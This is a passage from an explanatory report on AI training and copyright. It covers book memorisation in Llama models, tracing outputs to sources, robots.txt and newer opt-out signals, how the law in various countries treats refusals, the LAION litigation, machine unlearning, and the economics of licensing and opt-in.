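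Results varied widely. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. It shows the share of each book that falls within continuations with at least a given probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
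| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised practically all of Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it could produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. But most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Across random passages from Books3, the memorisation rate for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.6%. Developers who call memorisation rare can cite that average accurately, but it doesn't show how much of a particular book, such as *Harry Potter*, a model has memorised. The 200 books aren't a representative sample, because the researchers picked half of them deliberately, including well-known titles and works by authors suing Meta.

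When a model recites a long passage, that is strong evidence it was trained on the text, because it is very unlikely to produce the same words by chance. Cooper and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 with books published in 2025, after the model's training data ended. For one of these novels, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 continuations had a probability of around one in 10 quadrillion. The threshold for counting a passage as memorised is about 10 trillion times higher.

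Even when a model reproduces text from a book, the text may have come from somewhere else. Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books, could continue a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but these were quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model completed specific passages that were not in its training data. The evidence is strongest when the passage is long, distinctive and rarely quoted. Even then, it doesn't show whether the developer bought the book, pirated it or scraped it from a fan's website.

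*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that researchers have extracted verbatim or near-verbatim text from some commercial models too. GEMA based its case against OpenAI on lyrics that OpenAI's models recited. Lemley has represented both Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate how much Meta's Llama memorises.

However, a model's inability to recite a book doesn't prove that the book was missing from its training data. *Sandman Slim* was in Books3 and Meta trained Llama on Books3, yet no model in the study could reproduce even 0.4% of the novel. Longer prompts bring out more memorised text, but the gains level off and large parts of many books never appear. Membership inference doesn't reliably identify the training texts that a model can't recite, since *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference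 attacks on large language models* reports no correlation between the texts this method detects and the texts a model can recite.

### Tracing an output to its sources

Many chatbots now show links beside their answers, but these point to pages the system fetched while answering and don't identify the training data behind the rest of the answer. The links are also often missing. Kochetkov cites research by Hardinges and Bejan in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models gave no attribution.

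OLMoTrace, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models. When a model has written an answer, OLMoTrace looks for long stretches of it that appear word for word in the training data, highlights them, and shows the documents that contain them. This takes seconds, although the data runs to trillions of tokens.

A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but not that it did, particularly if the same words appear in hundreds of other documents. OLMoTrace also misses paraphrase and can't detect when a story borrows a novelist's style or plot. Other methods try to estimate how much each training item influenced an output, but they need access to the model as well as the data, and an item's influence is spread across many weights.

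OLMoTrace is possible because the Allen Institute publishes its training data. Outsiders cannot build such a tool if a developer keeps the data secret. OpenAI or Google could build an equivalent for its own models and let authors use it without releasing the full dataset, but authors would have to trust that the company had included all the data in the search.

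## Consent: how a creator can agree or refuse, and what a refusal achieves

An author who can't find out whether a developer trained on her last book may still want a say over the next one. The ways of agreeing and refusing are easy to confuse:

- A licence is permission on agreed terms, usually for a fee.
- Opt-in and opt-out are default rules. Under opt-in, a developer needs permission first, so silence counts as a refusal. Under opt-out, silence counts as permission.
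- A preference signal is a statement of the owner's wishes in a form that software can read. A crawler can ignore it.
- A technical block, such as a paywall or a server that turns away certain crawlers, works even on companies that would ignore a signal, although some find a way round it.

Most of the practical argument is about signals, because they are cheap and an opt-out law needs some way for people to opt out.

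### Refusing through robots.txt

The usual signal is robots.txt, which dates from 1994, long before anyone was collecting text for chatbots. To keep OpenAI's training crawler off an entire site, the owner writes two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second covers every page. The owner could instead list particular folders. But these lines don't affect any other company's crawler, so the owner has to keep a list of crawlers and update it whenever a new one appears. A rule for all crawlers would solve that, but it would also shut out search engines. The format also can't set a price, or allow a page to appear in search results but not in training data. Google partly fixes this by letting owners block the name `Google-Extended`, which refuses AI training without removing their pages from Google's search results.

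A bigger limitation is that creators often don't control the robots.txt file. A photographer whose pictures are on an agency's website, for example, can't edit the agency's file.

Several newer signals let owners refuse a particular use of their content instead of blocking a particular crawler. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, proposed a robots.txt line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. Adoption looks low. *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, found it on the sites of 21 of 502 news publishers. Really Simple Licensing also lets an owner offer terms, including payment. The owner adds a `License:` line to robots.txt that links to a file with the terms, as IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* describes.

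The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on AI preferences. Its August 2026 draft, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), lets an owner write `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` in robots.txt or send the same words with an individual page. The draft is not yet a standard and expires in February 2027.

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a simpler signal, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted to the working group the same day. The owner puts `__usage_ai-training` where a crawler's name would go, then lists pages as before. None of the three honoured it yet when Sasson (2026) reported on it two days later in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort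 voluntary and promises it "in the coming months".

Under this draft, a site owner who blocks every crawler with a wildcard has not refused training, according to KIberblick's *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (2026). Microsoft will stop accepting its older opt-out tags, NoArchive and NoCache, on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them must switch or lose their refusal. The same robots.txt line will also cover different uses at different companies. The draft deals only with training, but at Google the line will also cover the pages Gemini fetches while answering a question, according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026).

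### How many sites refuse, and whether crawlers comply

The best-known measurement of refusals, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., Data Provenance Initiative, 2024), examined about 14,000 web domains that supply text to three popular training collections. One of these is C4, a cleaned-up copy of part of Common Crawl. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, site owners used robots.txt to close off about 5% of all the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

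Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, far more than robots.txt did. A great deal of text therefore sat on sites whose terms forbade crawling that their robots.txt allowed. Some owners probably never thought to align the two, since lawyers tend to write the terms while web administrators handle robots.txt. A developer that follows only robots.txt can say that it respects opt-outs and still collect much of what owners tried to withhold.

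Evidence on compliance is discouraging, though it is mostly about crawlers in general. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies from 2025 which found that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter, that many rarely check robots.txt, and that some pose as crawlers with more generous access. It also cites a study that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions. Hutiri and colleagues work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a major record label, so they have an interest in stronger consent rules. The findings suggest that a refusal which one company obeys may not keep a work out of a dataset that somebody else compiles, but they don't show that the largest developers' declared crawlers routinely ignore robots.txt.

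### What the law makes of silence

Whether a refusal has any legal effect depends on the country:

| | If the rights holder says nothing | If the rights holder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general rule | Developers may copy works they can lawfully access | They need permission, if the refusal is valid |
| EU, scientific research | Research organisations may copy | No effect |
| Japan | Developers may analyse works, within limits | A technical restriction can take the work outside the exception |
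| Singapore | Developers may copy works they can lawfully access | No effect |
| UK | Developers need permission, with narrow exceptions | No refusal needed |
| US | Judges decide under fair use | Judges decide under fair use |

Under the EU's general rule, Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, a refusal covering works online must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with such refusals, and Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* notes that this applies to any provider doing business in the EU. In his opinion on Gemini, Advocate General Szpunar accepted both robots.txt and Google-Extended as ways to refuse. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he referred rights holders who want to check compliance to the public summaries of training content, but these summaries are little help to an individual author.

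The judges in GEMA's case against OpenAI read the EU exception more narrowly than Szpunar. They held that it covers copies made to build a dataset but not copies made in training the model, according to the headnotes published by Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025). If they are right, a developer needs a licence for the copies made in training even if nobody has opted out.

Japan's Article 30-4, which is reputed to be one of the most permissive rules, allows analysis of works where the purpose isn't to "enjoy" what they express and the use doesn't unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, points out that the law permits the analysis because nobody reads the work, which is odd from the point of view of translators, who fear that companies will analyse their work without reading it and build a competitor from the analysis.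 Japan's rule is closer to the EU's than it looks. Under official Japanese guidance, the exception does not cover material behind technical restrictions, including robots.txt, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Singapore's exception is more permissive in that it covers even pirated copies, provided the developer didn't know they were pirated. In December 2025, India's government proposed letting developers train on anything they had lawfully accessed, while requiring them to pay into a common fund. Creators would be paid but could no longer refuse. Australia announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a text and data mining exception.

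Britain came close to adopting the EU's approach. In December 2024 the government asked the public about four options and said that it preferred the last:

- Leave the law alone (10% of respondents chose this).
- Strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in all cases (81%).
- Create a broad exception with no opt-out (very few).
- Create an exception with an opt-out, plus transparency rules (3%).

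Most of the 11,520 responses came from the creative side and many followed template letters, so the percentages reflect how well each side organised more than they reflect public opinion. The objections are more informative. Creators argued that opting out would be so burdensome that most works would stay available for training and developers would have no reason to pay. Several developers predicted that so many owners would opt out that the exception would be nearly useless. The UK government concluded that it lacked the evidence to tell which would happen. In March 2026 it dropped the opt-out as its preferred option and put off reform. The practical stakes are smaller than they seem, because large developers mostly train abroad and the government also declined to extend UK copyright law to cover that training.

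### A refusal in ordinary language

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sells pictures through a stock agency whose website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". In 2021 LAION, a non-profit association, downloaded a preview of one of his photographs from that site while building a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions. LAION took links and captions from an American dataset, downloaded each image, used software to check that the caption matched, and published the links and captions without the images. Kneschke sued over the download.

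Kneschke lost twice in Hamburg, but the two courts differed over whether software could read the agency's sentence. In September 2024, the first court indicated that ordinary language could count as machine-readable. In December 2025, the appeal court held that he had not shown this was true in the second half of 2021, when LAION made the copy. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, sets out the reasoning.

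Under the appeal court's approach, the meaning of "machine-readable" depends on the technology available at the time. A language model in 2026 can easily interpret that sentence, so the same words might be a valid refusal now. Szpunar took a similar view: terms of service may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. Courts elsewhere have disagreed. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* contrasts an Amsterdam court, which required a refusal that automated systems can detect and process in practice, with a Danish court that accepted a policy on a public web page. The difference could matter a lot because terms of service restricted much more of C4 than robots.txt did. Not all of those terms would be valid refusals in Europe, but even a fraction of them would cover a large amount of text.

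The appeal court also found that LAION was a research organisation. The research exception has no opt-out, so even a correctly written robots.txt file would not have won Kneschke the case. Commercial developers can use LAION's free list, but they must download the images themselves and need their own legal basis for doing so.

The Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the Laion case for 3 September 2026. Days later it was about to refer the case to the EU's top court, according to Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026). Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the Federal Court's decision.

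### A copy on someone else's site

Creators' work turns up in places they don't control, such as fan sites, reposts and video platforms. In GEMA's case against Suno, for example, the judgment of LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court, records that GEMA had declared a refusal in the legal notice on its own website. Suno's copies came from YouTube, where a crawler would not encounter that notice.

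In the British consultation, rights holders wanted a single opt-out to bind every developer, wherever the work appeared. Developers wanted to check for an opt-out only at the place where they collected the copy. That rule is easy for a crawler to follow, but the creator's refusal no longer applies if a stranger reposts the work elsewhere without it. A rule tied to the work would also cover reposts, but it would need a public register and software that recognises copies. That seems feasible for sound recordings and whole books, which have standard identifiers, and much harder for a poem in the middle of a forum post. A register would also have to deal with shared works, such as a song whose lyricist refuses but whose composer doesn't.

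The lawful access condition helps authors most when the source is obviously illegal, such as a shadow library. Szpunar would not let developers use the EU exception for such sources, even if the author had not refused. The condition helps less when the owner of an ordinary website has copied a short story without asking.

### A refusal after training

A refusal that arrives between crawling and training is fairly easy to honour. The Swiss developers of Apertus, a family of open models released in 2025, applied websites' January 2025 robots.txt files to pages crawled in earlier years. OpenAI objected to such a duty in the British consultation, arguing that every new training run would need a fresh legal review of old data. Apertus suggests that the technical part of the duty is manageable, at least for robots.txt.

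Once a model has trained on a work, the only certain way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which for a leading model is far too expensive to do for one author. Machine unlearning tries to get a similar result more cheaply, usually through brief extra training that makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. In *MUSE* (2024), Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight such methods on models with seven billion weights, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced recitation to some degree, but they often damaged the models' other abilities and worked poorly for large removals or for successive requests, which a developer receiving opt-outs every week would have to handle.

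Removed material may also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took models that had undergone unlearning and stored their weights with less numerical precision, a routine way to save memory. Models treated with methods designed to preserve usefulness showed an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before this step and 83% after it. The methods seem to have hidden much of the knowledge instead of deleting it.

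Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that even perfect unlearning would not get a developer out of legal trouble. They assume the best case, in which the treated model gives every possible answer *y* to every prompt *x* with the same probability as a model retrained without the works:

P\*(y | x) = P(y | x; retrained model)

Even if a model unlearns a work, the developer has already copied it, and unlearning has been compared to a thief returning the goods. The comparison is convincing if the copying was unlawful. But it assumes that training without permission infringes copyright, which the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did not accept on the facts before them. Where a developer trained lawfully and the author refused later, there is no infringement to cure, and effective unlearning would be a way of respecting the author's wishes.

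A developer could instead plan for withdrawals before training, as the Allen Institute for AI did with FlexOlmo in 2025. Each data owner starts from a copy of the same public model and trains an extra module on its own data, without handing the data over. The developer then combines the modules into one model, where a small component called a router selects the modules that process each piece of text. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes that owner's module and leaves the rest in place. In the institute's tests, the combined model scored 41% better on average, in relative terms, than the public model alone.

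FlexOlmo suits a newspaper or a scientific publisher. A single novel is far too little text for a module, so a novelist would have to join a shared one and could not easily withdraw without the other contributors. Removing a module works only if the public model was never trained on its data, and it doesn't affect copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

### Would opt-in be workable?

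These difficulties make up much of the case for opt-in. Copyright normally requires permission first, and an opt-out reverses that, which benefits the party with more lawyers and engineers. Individual creators are the least likely to opt out, because they don't know how or can't find every copy. A late refusal also achieves little, whereas under opt-in creators don't have to act to keep their work out of training.

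Opt-in also appears to be popular. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI researchers and industry professionals on whether companies should be able to train on public data without the copyright holder's explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against it and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% among the practitioners. The respondents were volunteers from university email lists and sites such as Reddit, so the exact figures don't mean much, but a gap of that size would probably remain in a better sample.

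The main reply, which Sag makes in his brief on fair use, is that nobody can license the internet. This reply combines two separate claims, that models would be much worse without unlicensed text and that buying permission is impractical.

Researchers have run some direct tests of the first claim. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on web data, with and without the sites that had opted out. As of January 2025, honouring the opt-outs barely reduced the models' general knowledge. Leaving out the major publishers did weaken the models in specialised areas such as biomedicine. These tests covered opt-out, whereas under opt-in the developer would also lose every site that had said nothing.

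The Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or under an open licence, comes closer to testing opt-in. Its compilers trained two models on it with seven billion weights each. These performed about as well as the same-sized versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 (released in 2023), which were trained with similar amounts of computing power. Apertus, which has up to 70 billion weights, did well against other open models, but its developers relied on opt-outs. So a developer can build a respectable model from public-domain and openly licensed text, but nobody has shown that it can build a leading one. An open licence is also a weak form of consent. Many people chose theirs before chatbots existed, often on the condition that users credit them, and a model's answers rarely give that credit.

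In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book, half of a $5,000 fee, to let a technology company train on it for three years, and each author could refuse. At $5,000 each, licensing the 482,460 books in Anthropic's settlement would cost $2.4 billion, compared with the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay. That is expensive but possible. For the web, spending one cent to clear each of the 250 billion pages in Common Crawl would cost $2.5 billion before any owner was paid. The claim that licensing can't work at scale is therefore strong for scattered web pages but weak for books, music catalogues and newspaper archives, which are also the works whose owners are suing.

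The licensing market is growing unevenly. In response to a UK government consultation, the Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed work to AI companies or were in talks. In its own response, the Creators' Rights Alliance said that few deals benefit individual creators and that payments are likely to be very small. Some deals also involve little consent in any ordinary sense. Reddit, for example, licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI under terms they accepted when they signed up.

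Hutiri and colleagues think a single yes or no at training time is too crude because it commits a creator to every future use of the model. They propose also checking consent when someone uses the model. A musician could permit imitations for teaching but not for advertising, and software would check each request against those conditions before the model generated anything. This could also cover style and voice, which copyright mostly doesn't protect. It should work best when a user asks for an artist by name. Requests that describe the sound without naming anyone would be much harder to detect. The developer would also still run the check.
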